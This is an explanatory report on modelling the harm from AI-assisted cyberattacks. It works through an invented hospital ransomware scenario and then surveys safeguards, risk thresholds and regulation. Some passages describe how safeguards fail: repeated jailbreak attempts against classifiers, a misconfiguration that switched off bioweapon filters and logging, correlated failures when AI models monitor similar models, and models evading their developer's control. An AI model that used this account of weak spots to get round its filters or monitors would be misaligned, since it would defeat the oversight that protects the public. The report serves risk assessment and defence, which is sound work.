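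Halving the probability of any step halves the damage, so defenders should not necessarily spend their next euro on the step with the largest share. It may be much cheaper to halve the 0.8 for backups than the 0.4 for passwords. The shares are a better guide to where AI could still increase the damage. If a new model made the password step certain to succeed, the damage would be 2.5 times as large, compared with only a quarter larger if it made the backups certain to fail. Developers therefore have most reason to test whether their models help with the steps that still stop many attackers, and to restrict that help.

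Bottlenecks can also be defined by cost instead of probability, as Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) do in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They chose thirteen major attacks, including Stuxnet and WannaCry, and asked ten offensive security specialists at Google to estimate the working days and expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. Any phase that made up at least 10% of the total cost counted as a bottleneck.

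| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious program | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information on the target | 7 | 19% |
| Carrying out the final aim | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the program | 4 | 8% |

Some of these averages are fragile. The final phase cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without the SolarWinds espionage campaign.

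The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same step. In some of their models, Murray and colleagues set the success rate for gathering information and preparing tools to 100%, because an attacker who tries can hardly fail. These steps are therefore no obstacle when measured by probability, but they are the two largest when measured by cost. An AI model that made them cheap would mainly allow more attempts, which an analyst who looked only at −log p would miss. Where the data allow, it makes sense to calculate both, using costs to assess how many attempts there might be and probabilities to assess how likely they are to succeed.

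Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, doubts that bottlenecks matter so much. He argues that no single task holds back most of the cybercrime economy, and that AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. The hospital example fits his description, since four modest increases nearly triple the damage. This is a good reason not to build a whole defence around one step, but the shares are just as useful for comparing steps.

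### Attributing the uplift to its causes

Bottleneck shares describe how hard an attack is, but to choose a safeguard, the developer also needs to know which factors produced the increase in harm. Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The analyst switches the factors one at a time from their values without AI to their values with AI, records how much each switch changes total harm, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order.

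In dollars the order matters, because a later switch acts on a larger total. On a logarithmic scale it doesn't, and the calculation reduces to:

share of a factor = log(its value with AI / its value without AI) / log(total with AI / total without AI)

| Factor | Increase | Share of the uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per group | × 1.5 | 38% |
| An employee gives away a password | × 1.33 | 27% |
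| Number of groups | × 1.2 | 17% |
| The group enters the network | × 1.2 | 17% |
| Detection, backups, damage per success | × 1 | 0% |

The number of attacks, which combines groups and attempts per group, accounts for about 56% of the uplift. The higher success rate accounts for the other 44%.

Across SaferAI's nine scenarios, none of the four main factors (actors, attempts, success and damage) was consistently the largest contributor. A factor that mattered most in one scenario could be negligible in another, or even fall. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts raise the risk of police attention and need infrastructure that gangs lack. This is plausible, but they also gave much lower figures for quantities than the human experts did, so it would be premature to ignore the number of attempts.

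Within the attack itself, five steps contributed most to the rise in success rates: getting in, running malicious code, gaining privileges, moving through the network and causing the final damage. Getting in was among the most important steps in many scenarios but contributed negatively in others, probably in part because the simulated experts gave narrow ranges.

In the small-company scenario, most of the increase in success with late-2025 AI came from gaining privileges and little from moving through the network, which is why moving through the network became the bigger obstacle of the two. With a model that solves both benchmarks, the contributions were more even. A safeguard that concentrates on the step AI helps with most today may therefore cover a smaller share of the uplift from the next model.

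### What a safeguard removes

Suppose the developer adds a filter that returns 80% of AI-assisted attempts to the success rate without AI. The other 20% keep the full benefit. The average probability of success becomes

0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 0.096 = 0.0672

The 120 groups still make 3,600 attempts a year, so the annual damage is

3,600 × 0.0672 × $200,000 ≈ $48.4 million

The damage falls by $20.7 million, which is only 46% of the $45.1 million uplift. The filter lowers the success rate but does nothing about the number of attempts, and more than half of the uplift (on the logarithmic scale) came from there. Here is how it compares with some alternatives:

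| Measure | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Annual damage | Uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 0.096 | $69.1 million | 0% |
| Filter that works on 80% of attempts | 3,600 | 0.0672 | $48.4 million | 46% |
| Filter that works on all attempts | 3,600 | 0.06 | $43.2 million | 57% |
| Bans that prevent 80% of the additional attempts | 2,320 | 0.096 | $44.5 million | 54% |
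| The 80% filter and the bans together | 2,320 | 0.0672 | $31.2 million | 84% |

Bans that prevent 80% of the additional attempts do nearly as much as a perfect filter. If both cost the same, adding the bans would be a better use of the money than improving the filter from 80% to 100%. The residual risk of $31.2 million is acceptable only if it falls within the limit, which this calculation can't determine.

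The result depends on what refused attackers do next. Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their models because determined attackers could still get round them. They suggest that future versions multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That probability should multiply only the uplift. Multiplying the whole $69.1 million by 20% gives $13.8 million, which is less than the damage without any AI, because it assumes that refused attackers do no damage at all. Multiplying only the uplift gives $24 million + 20% × $45.1 million, or about $33 million. This assumes that the refused groups also go back to their old number of attempts. The difference between $33 million and $48.4 million comes entirely from this assumption, so the analyst should state it next to the result.

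### Safeguards that fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* page (2026) says that in October 2024 the company planned four layers for its more dangerous models: access controls, real-time filters, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to newly discovered weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends defence in depth for general-purpose AI, including barriers outside the model, but says it is unlikely to be enough by itself.

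A second barrier adds less protection the more often it fails in the same cases as the first. If two barriers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time. If the second fails in half of the cases where the first does, both fail together 5% of the time. Testing each barrier separately gives 10% for both in either situation, so a developer has to test the second barrier on the attempts that got past the first to tell the two situations apart.

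*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the extreme case of ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time and whose failures are perfectly correlated, so the chance that all ten fail is still 10%. The paper concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of existing techniques, even if it fails more often. In a hypothetical case, a developer has one technique that fails 10% of the time and can add one of two others. If the added technique fails 5% of the time, but only when the first does, both fail together 5% of the time. If it instead fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, both fail together only 2% of the time.

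Shared training is one source of correlation. Developers increasingly use AI models to check other AI models, and a filter built from the same model family as the system it guards may misjudge the same requests. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes this problem in software development, where one family of models may write the code, defend it and test it. The paper cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself.

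Nominally separate barriers, such as blocking and monitoring, can also fail together if one setting controls both. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off the blocking of dangerous biology requests for outside contractors. It also turned off logging, so nobody reviewed the flagged traffic, and the gap lasted eleven months. When Anthropic later ran an AI model over the affected chats, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams.

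An analyst can look for such dependencies by putting the safeguards into a fault tree and checking whether any setting, data set, supplier or employee appears in more than one branch. Safeguards run by different organisations are less likely to fail for the same reason. A hospital's backups, for example, don't depend on the AI developer's settings.

### Evidence for the assumed effect

The 80% in the hospital example is the share of attempts that lose the benefit of AI. Published figures often measure something else. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic about tests of its filters. The 4.4% can't be used as the share of criminals who get through, because a criminal can try more than once. If each try had an independent 4.4% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have a 59% chance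 of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.956²⁰). Real tries are not independent, and the developer may ban the account well before the twentieth, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. A test that follows one person through a whole attempt would be more useful than a rate per prompt.

Clymer and colleagues design such a test. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. A red team tries to get the protected model to fulfil them, and the developer records how much time each member spends for each request fulfilled. The developer then uses the time lost to estimate risk:

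annual risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the damage per success, *p(t)* is the probability of success after investing time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest. If safeguards delay an attacker by 60 days, the attacker's chance of success on day 160 is the same as it would have been on day 100 without them. Suppose that every attempt needs exactly 100 days of work without safeguards, that 30% of attackers would persist for 100 days, and that 10% would persist for 160. The safeguards then cut the success rate from 30% to 10%.

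The method converts red-team results into the units of a risk model, which few other tests do. Two of its limits matter for the hospital example. The first is that it treats the number of attempts as fixed, so it can't show whether safeguards discourage anyone from starting. The second is that it suits long projects that need many requests. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, and a phishing message may need only a few.

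The quality of the evidence also depends on the red team. Its members should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers in the scenario, earn substantial rewards for success, and have no stake in a reassuring result, such as shares in the company. Clymer and colleagues test bans separately, because constantly banning the testers would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. Testers are told when they would have lost their account and given a time penalty, which a second team estimates by trying to regain access.

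Even a good test before release involves few people and limited time. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, can extend testing for as long as the model is in use. A lack of reports is reassuring only if many capable people are looking and the reward is worth their effort.

Usage data show how real attackers use AI models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, which have stronger safeguards against such use. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if attackers had considered the cheaper models good enough, or if its monitoring had missed them. Monitoring can fail together with the safeguards,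 as in the contractor case, where the same fault that let requests through also kept them out of the review. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* adds that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work, so that each developer sees only part of the operation.

For the hospital model, a sensible analyst would enter a range, perhaps 50% to 90%, rather than a single figure of 80%. The damage would then lie between $45.8 million and $56.2 million. This range is fairly narrow because the filter does not change the number of attempts, however well it works.

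### Adaptation and displacement

The estimate is based on how attackers behaved during the tests, but attackers adapt to new defences. Anthropic's threat report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to check whether security products were detecting its malicious programs and to rebuild automatically any that were detected. Each new detection rule gained defenders much less time than it used to. If the hospitals improve their detection software, the analyst should therefore assume that the benefit will shrink over the year unless the hospitals keep updating it. The model's safeguards also weaken as more people look for gaps and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the limit, which left time for a developer that had promised to respond within one month,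 but ransomware gangs work faster than the three months in this example.

Attackers can also switch to another AI system. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly encountered attackers who appeared to use several models. If half of the attempts that the hospital filter stops move to an equally helpful model, only 40% of attempts return to the old success rate. The damage is then $58.8 million instead of $48.4 million, and the filter removes 23% of the uplift instead of 46%. The original estimate would also have attributed too much of the damage to the developer's model, because some of the groups could have got similar help elsewhere.

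The alternative is often an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the two leading open models it tested in mid-2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing centre, found that model as capable at hacking as a closed model from four months earlier. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can undo its training to refuse. Of the measures in the table, only those that act on the later steps in the world or on the size of the harm remain fully available.

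A developer of open-weight models can still choose when to release them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and gave selected security partners early access. The model had outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, with 84.5%. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then released the weights under a permissive licence. Some flaws can be repaired in two weeks, but a regional hospital could hardly replace its backup system in that time.

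An article in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems. This seems right for abilities that open models already have. For newer abilities, safeguards on closed models still give defenders time to prepare. If an open model catches up after six months, the hospital filter prevents about $10.4 million of damage in total, instead of $20.7 million a year indefinitely. Its total value also depends largely on what the hospitals do in those six months.

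### Costs to legitimate users

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. Attackers are rare, so even a small error rate affects many legitimate users. If one biology question in 10,000 is malicious and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it blocks about 100 harmless questions for each malicious one. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a less capable model. It accepted blocking harmless questions because misuse could be catastrophic. An update in August 2026 cut the number of diverted questions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health and education, but professional work in areas such as virology remained blocked.

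In cybersecurity, the risk model should include some of this cost, because defenders use the same abilities as attackers. Suppose the filter also stops hospital security teams from using the model, so the criminals' program runs undetected 55% of the time instead of 50%. The damage rises from $48.4 million to $53.2 million, and the filter loses almost a quarter of its benefit. Giving verified defenders separate access avoids this loss, provided the developer checks carefully who they are. In the contractor case, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers.

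## Deciding how much risk is acceptable

With the 80% filter in place, the invented hospital scenario still costs $24.4 million a year more than without AI ($48.4 million minus $24 million). Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm people will tolerate, who suffers it and who benefits from the AI model. A risk model can provide the estimate, the range around it and the assumptions behind both, but it can't determine how much risk is acceptable.

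Whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk should do so before seeing the risk estimate. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that companies have strong incentives to argue afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats setting the acceptance criteria as a step to finish before the assessment begins.

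### One estimate, two verdicts

Suppose the limit is that the extra damage may average at most $30 million a year. The filter passes, because $24.4 million is below the limit. A more cautious decision-maker might instead allow at most a 5% chance that the extra damage exceeds $50 million a year. To apply this rule, the analyst needs the whole distribution. Suppose it is log-normal, its mean is $24.4 million and the standard deviation of its logarithm is 1. Its median is then 24.4 × e^(−0.5), or $14.8 million, and

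P(extra damage > $50 million) = 1 − Φ(ln(50 / 14.8)) ≈ 11%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same filter now fails. (The 11% expresses doubt about the yearly average.) Here are both rules applied to the safeguards from the mitigation example, with the same spread each time:

| Safeguards | Average extra damage | At most $30 million? | Chance of more than $50 million | At most 5%? |
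|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $45.1 million | No | 27% | No |
| Filter | $24.4 million | Yes | 11% | No |
| Bans | $20.5 million | Yes | 8% | No |
| Filter and bans | $7.2 million | Yes | 0.7% | Yes |

Before applying either rule, the analyst has to check whether the estimate is a mean or a median. If $24.4 million were the median, the mean would be $40.2 million, and the filter would fail the first rule too.

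A rule that limits the chance of exceeding a figure ignores how large the losses beyond it could be. In the hospital example, if the analysts were far less certain, with a log standard deviation of 3 and the same mean, the chance of exceeding $50 million would fall to 4% and the risk would pass the filter. This is because most of the distribution would lie close to zero, with the damage concentrated in a thin tail. Banks have the same problem with "value at risk", the loss that they expect to exceed only, say, 5% of the time. As Touzet and colleagues explain, conditional value at risk averages the losses beyond that point. It rises from $127 million to $445 million as the uncertainty in the example grows, so a limit on this measure would catch the large losses that the 5% rule misses.

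Many industries use two limits. In British nuclear regulation, according to Koessler and colleagues, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means adding safeguards until their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. If the hospital limits were $30 million and $5 million, the filter alone would leave the developer between them. Adding the bans would prevent another $17.2 million of damage a year, so the developer would have to add them if they cost $2 million to run. Critics find the principle vague and fear that it stifles innovation, but it prevents a developer from ceasing to reduce risk once it is just below the upper limit.

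### What a limit has to specify

A figure such as $30 million is hard to interpret without knowing what it covers and, most importantly, what baseline it is measured against. Where AI worsens an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the absolute increase in risk rather than the percentage increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They leave open whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market and, if so, whose.

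The choice of baseline can determine whether a release counts as acceptable. Suppose each of ten successive models adds $20 million in yearly damage compared with the one before. If the limit is a $30 million increase over the previous model, every release meets it, yet yearly damage ends up $200 million higher. Measured from a fixed baseline without AI, the second release would already break the limit. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, warn that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. Competition adds to the problem, because each company could excuse its own recklessness by pointing to what it expects other companies to do.

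A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it counts harm that one developer could not prevent by holding back a release. The increase in risk over existing systems is useful for judging a particular release, but a comparison with a world without AI helps show whether the total risk has grown too large. A regulator needs to track that total even if every developer stays within a limit on the increase.

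The limit also has to match the scenarios it is applied to. American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the overall allowance about the same. An AI developer that applied a limit meant for all cyberattacks to each of nine scenarios separately would allow itself nine times the risk. The period over which risk is counted matters too. Koessler and colleagues note that making a biological weapon may take several years, so a twelve-month period, though it fits the business year, would miss some of the harm.

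Regulators have mostly set acceptable risk levels by copying other industries or countries. Some have looked at the risks people already accept, for example by driving, and a few have weighed costs against benefits. Many have settled on a one-in-a-million chance of death per person per year. They agree much less about accidents that kill 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the yearly probability considered unacceptable for such an accident is one in 10,000 under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances and one in a billion under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so an AI developer that copies other industries still has a wide range to choose from.

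Cost-benefit analysis would suit AI better in principle, because AI's benefits may be unlike those of any other industry, but those benefits are hard to measure. Maritime regulators adopted aviation's accepted ratio of benefit to deaths and used company revenue to measure the benefit. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery made with it.

### Harm limits and capability thresholds

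Instead of limits on harm, most AI developers use capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of ability.

| | Harm limit | Capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Likelihood and severity of damage | What the model can do |
| What it needs | Estimates for every factor, including attackers and defences | A test that brings out the model's full ability |
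| How a developer could game it | Favourable assumptions, scenarios or baselines | Weak testing or vague wording |
| How readers may misread it | As a precise measurement of danger | As a line between safe and unsafe models |

Koessler and colleagues consider harm limits the more principled of the two. Harm limits let a developer express cyber and biological risks in the same unit and so avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting the other. They also stay valid as technology changes, because they don't prescribe particular safeguards. The main argument against relying on them is that risk estimates are still poor. A strict limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different stages, such as the chance of acquiring a biological agent and the chance of releasing it. This makes it harder for any single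 assessor to skew the total, although whoever combines the estimates can still do so.

Capability thresholds avoid the hardest estimates, but they can be misplaced. A developer that considers whether an ability could lead to disaster, but not how likely that is, may set the threshold too low and restrict a harmless model, or set it too high. Jackson and colleagues find that company thresholds for cyberattacks focus on spectacular new abilities and may miss gradual improvements in ordinary attacks. Many thresholds also depend on words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which a developer can reinterpret as its models improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company ruled out "severe harm" without defining it.

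Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using harm limits to help set capability thresholds. The developer chooses a limit on harm, builds a risk model, and uses it to work out what level of capability would push the risk over the limit. The developer then bases the release decision mainly on that threshold, but the harm estimate also informs the decision directly, for example by triggering a report to the board or further tests.

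The hospital example shows how this works. With a limit of $30 million on top of the $24 million baseline, 3,600 attempts a year and $200,000 of damage per success, the highest acceptable success rate without safeguards is

$54 million / (3,600 × $200,000) = 7.5%

With AI, the three later steps have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.8. Dividing 7.5% by their product gives 31%. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when gangs using it get a password in 31% of attempts, barely above the 30% they manage without AI. The margin is so small because gangs with AI also make more attempts and enter networks more easily. If they still made only 2,000 attempts a year, the threshold would be 56%.

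Testing the AI model can't show how many attempts attackers will make, so a developer could get a lenient threshold just by assuming that they won't try more often. Much of the threshold comes from assumptions about criminals, even though it looks like a technical fact about the model. Anyone judging it needs to see the calculation as well as the result. The developer should recalculate it when attackers' behaviour changes, even if the model stays the same.

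The 2024 advice to let harm estimates inform decisions without determining them is still sensible, given how wide the published ranges are. However, developers have been slow to use such estimates in their decisions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in 2026 that capability thresholds were still the usual way of deciding what risk to accept, and that developers compared their models with different baselines.

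### Paired triggers

A single capability threshold specifies when a developer must act but not how strong its safeguards must be. Campos and colleagues pair risk indicators with control indicators to specify both.

In the hospital example, the risk indicator could be how often a gang using the model gets a password in the trial with hospital staff. The control indicator could be the share of attempts that the filter returns to the 6% success rate without AI. If *p* is the success rate of unfiltered attempts and *c* is the filter's share, the limit (in millions of dollars) requires

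720 × [p − c × (p − 0.06)] − 24 ≤ 30

The 720 is 3,600 attempts multiplied by $0.2 million. Solving for *c* gives the pairs:

| Risk indicator: passwords obtained | Success rate without the filter | Control indicator: share the filter must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of attempts | 9.6% | at least 58% |
| 60% of attempts | 14.4% | at least 82% |
| 80% of attempts | 19.2% | at least 89% |

Campos and colleagues observe that few mitigations exist in practice for the most serious risks. Developers often have to treat the strength of their controls as fixed and limit the model's abilities instead.

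A single control can't always keep risk within a limit. If attempts rose above 4,500 a year, even a perfect filter would leave more than $30 million of extra damage. The rule that allows only a 5% chance of exceeding $50 million would require the average to be below about $15.9 million. A perfect filter leaves $19.2 million, so meeting that rule would also require bans or some other measure that lowers the number of attempts. This is why Campos and colleagues also want developers to monitor indicators outside the model, such as how much cybercriminals use AI.

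Campos and colleagues describe the overall tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among its risks. A company that wants a stronger coding model could accept more risk from cyberattacks, but then it would have to accept less risk elsewhere. The controls include protecting the model from theft and limiting misuse by customers. For the most capable models, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that the model itself won't cause harm. In early 2025 they knew of no method that could give high assurance of this for large language models.

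### A network for cyber thresholds

A paired trigger still treats 59% and 57% as different in kind, although a test could easily fail to distinguish them. Jackson and colleagues propose attaching probabilities to cyber thresholds and calculating them with a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to its causes.

One method starts with a description of an intolerable situation, in which AI changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond, and splits it into measurable variables. For phishing, these include how realistic the messages are, how well attackers tailor them to each victim, how automated the campaign is and how many attacks take place. Each variable has a few possible states. The variables form a network that ends in the threshold itself, which has states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable".

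In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, 54% of recipients clicked on links in fully automated AI phishing messages, about the same as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for traditional messages. Industry records show 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as five years earlier, but they don't show how much of the rise AI caused.

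The network can combine opinion with data by treating an expert's estimate as an imaginary set of observations. Suppose an expert expects 40% of recipients to click, and the analyst gives this estimate the same weight as 20 observed messages, 8 of which were clicked. A trial then records 54 clicks from 100 messages. The combined estimate is 62 clicks from 120 messages, or 52%. If the expert were more confident, the analyst would count the estimate as more messages, and the result would be further from the trial's 54%.

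Once the network is running, analysts can set the final state to "intolerable" and see which causes become most likely, or change one variable at a time to find out which matters most. These analyses could give a developer an early warning on a single variable before the overall risk reaches the limit.

Checking the network is harder because no data exist on past crossings of an "intolerable" threshold. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest indirect tests, such as whether the network would have predicted later incidents from earlier information. Companies may exaggerate phishing in industry reports to sell products. Somebody also has to keep revising the network's structure as well as its figures. The network doesn't remove the need for a value judgement. If it gives a 20% chance that the risk is intolerable, someone still has to decide what "intolerable" means and whether 20% is too much.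 Jackson and colleagues call this a societal challenge that statistics can't settle.

### What the rules ask

The European Commission's Code of Practice requires developers to define their own acceptance criteria. For each systemic risk, they must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. They may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks that always count as systemic. They must then justify how their criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

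Developers must also leave a safety margin to allow for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people bypass or switch off. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. In the hospital example, adding 25% to the estimate would raise it to $30.5 million and turn a pass into a fail, so the choice of margin can matter as much as the choice of limit. If the analyst has already widened the estimate to allow for weak tests, the margin may count the same uncertainty twice.

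If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, the developer must deal with it before going ahead. That can mean adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. The developer's report to the AI Office must explain why it considers the risk acceptable, what margin it used and what would make the explanation invalid. These requirements are useful because they open the reasoning to challenge, but two developers could follow the same procedure and accept very different amounts of harm.

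California's law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, gives a figure for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
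- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The hospital scenario falls outside this definition because criminals direct the attacks and each one causes about $200,000 of damage. Even 5,000 such attacks, costing $1 billion in total, would not count if they were separate incidents. A developer that modelled only the risks SB 53 defines as catastrophic would miss harm that builds up from many small events.

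The definition also lacks a probability. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in 100 or one in 100,000, so the law identifies the kind of disaster developers must consider but not how unlikely it has to be. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. This approach should produce better evidence for later rules, and it has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. For now, though, Californian developers choose how much risk to accept.

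### Calls for official limits

Most researchers who have written about harm limits want a public body to set them. Campos and colleagues would have regulators set them through a democratic process, and would ask developers to state their own tolerance until regulators do so. One of their examples is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. Jackson and colleagues add a reason specific to AI-enabled attacks, that most people exposed to them never chose the risk and have little influence over the companies that create it.

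*Guardrails for growth*, published by the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. The first is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and of risk thresholds. The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. Responsibility is currently divided between departments. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the science department, which runs AISI, says it doesn't set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in areas that belong to other departments. A single AI model can create risks in several of those areas at once, so someone would also have to set a limit on the total risk.

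Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities. It proposes progressively stricter limits on AI systems that do AI research as those systems work more independently. It also calls for legislation to establish in advance the authority to restrict other activities, for example by limiting access to computing power.

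These would be limits on capabilities and activities, so a government could enforce them without first agreeing on an estimate of harm. It would still need to justify where it set each boundary. The company has a commercial interest in how governments draw such boundaries, but its proposal would bind Microsoft too. It also agrees with the parliamentary committee that private companies shouldn't decide these questions alone.

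### How other industries combine estimates and fixed requirements

Older industries have had decades to work out how far to trust a risk estimate. In nuclear power, the test case was the 1975 reactor study WASH-1400. It put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its executive summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the study's methods but found that it had greatly understated its uncertainty, and the group couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary.

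Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a series of equipment failures and human errors. The safety rules had concentrated on large pipe breaks, whereas WASH-1400 had drawn attention to small leaks and operators' mistakes. Touzet and colleagues say the accident showed the value of the new methods, since traditional analysis had struggled to predict such a combination of failures. WASH-1400's account of how accidents develop was therefore a good guide to what needed fixing, even though its total risk estimate was a poor basis for telling the public that reactors were safe. The same is probably true of AI risk models now.

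American regulators later used risk limits in much the way Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI. Their safety goals help them decide whether plants need new general requirements. They also kept the fixed requirements, which a plant must meet however unlikely the accident. Touzet and colleagues find such a mixture in every industry they examined:

| Industry | How it uses estimates | Example of a fixed requirement |
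|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | To estimate how often the core suffers damage, how often radiation escapes and what it does to the public | The plant must survive a major coolant pipe break even if a safety system fails at the same time |
| Aviation | To rank hazards and keep catastrophic failures below one per billion flight hours | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off |
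| Finance | To keep likely losses within a stated risk appetite | The bank must withstand a severe recession scenario set by regulators |
| US Navy's SUBSAFE programme | Only for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries | Verified evidence must show that the hull stays watertight and the submarine can recover from flooding |

Finance depends most on estimates. It has plenty of data on ordinary losses, and a bank can survive many of them. SUBSAFE, which the Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, is at the other extreme. It doesn't accept probabilities as grounds for certification because nobody can verify them. Engineers must instead produce records of observations, measurements or tests. Without these records, a submarine isn't certified, however good the work was. Separate groups control design, materials and construction so that each can check the others.

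Aviation moved towards risk estimates from the late 1990s, because complying with design rules had not prevented accidents caused by a mixture of people, procedures and technology. But it kept the engine-failure rule. The two approaches complement each other because fixed requirements protect against known accidents even when the estimated probabilities are wrong, while estimates help find dangerous combinations that no requirement covers.

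### Can AI systems meet fixed requirements?

Touzet and colleagues conclude from this comparison that AI needs both approaches. They go further for the gravest harms, arguing that the probability of these "must be zero" and wanting proof that an AI system can't cause them.

Nuclear power, aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme (SUBSAFE) show that a fixed requirement can be worth having when it covers a specific accident and has a clear test, but none of them guarantees zero risk. A nuclear plant that can survive every accident on the regulator's list can still melt down in an accident that isn't on it. Aviation standards allow a catastrophic failure about once per billion flight hours, or once in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flight. SUBSAFE provides only "maximum reasonable assurance".

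It is difficult to predict how trained AI systems might fail. Engineers can list the pipes in a reactor and use physics to predict what happens if one breaks. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make a similar list for a general-purpose model, whose abilities may surprise its developer. Such a model can also find ways round a rule that seemed clear, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control.

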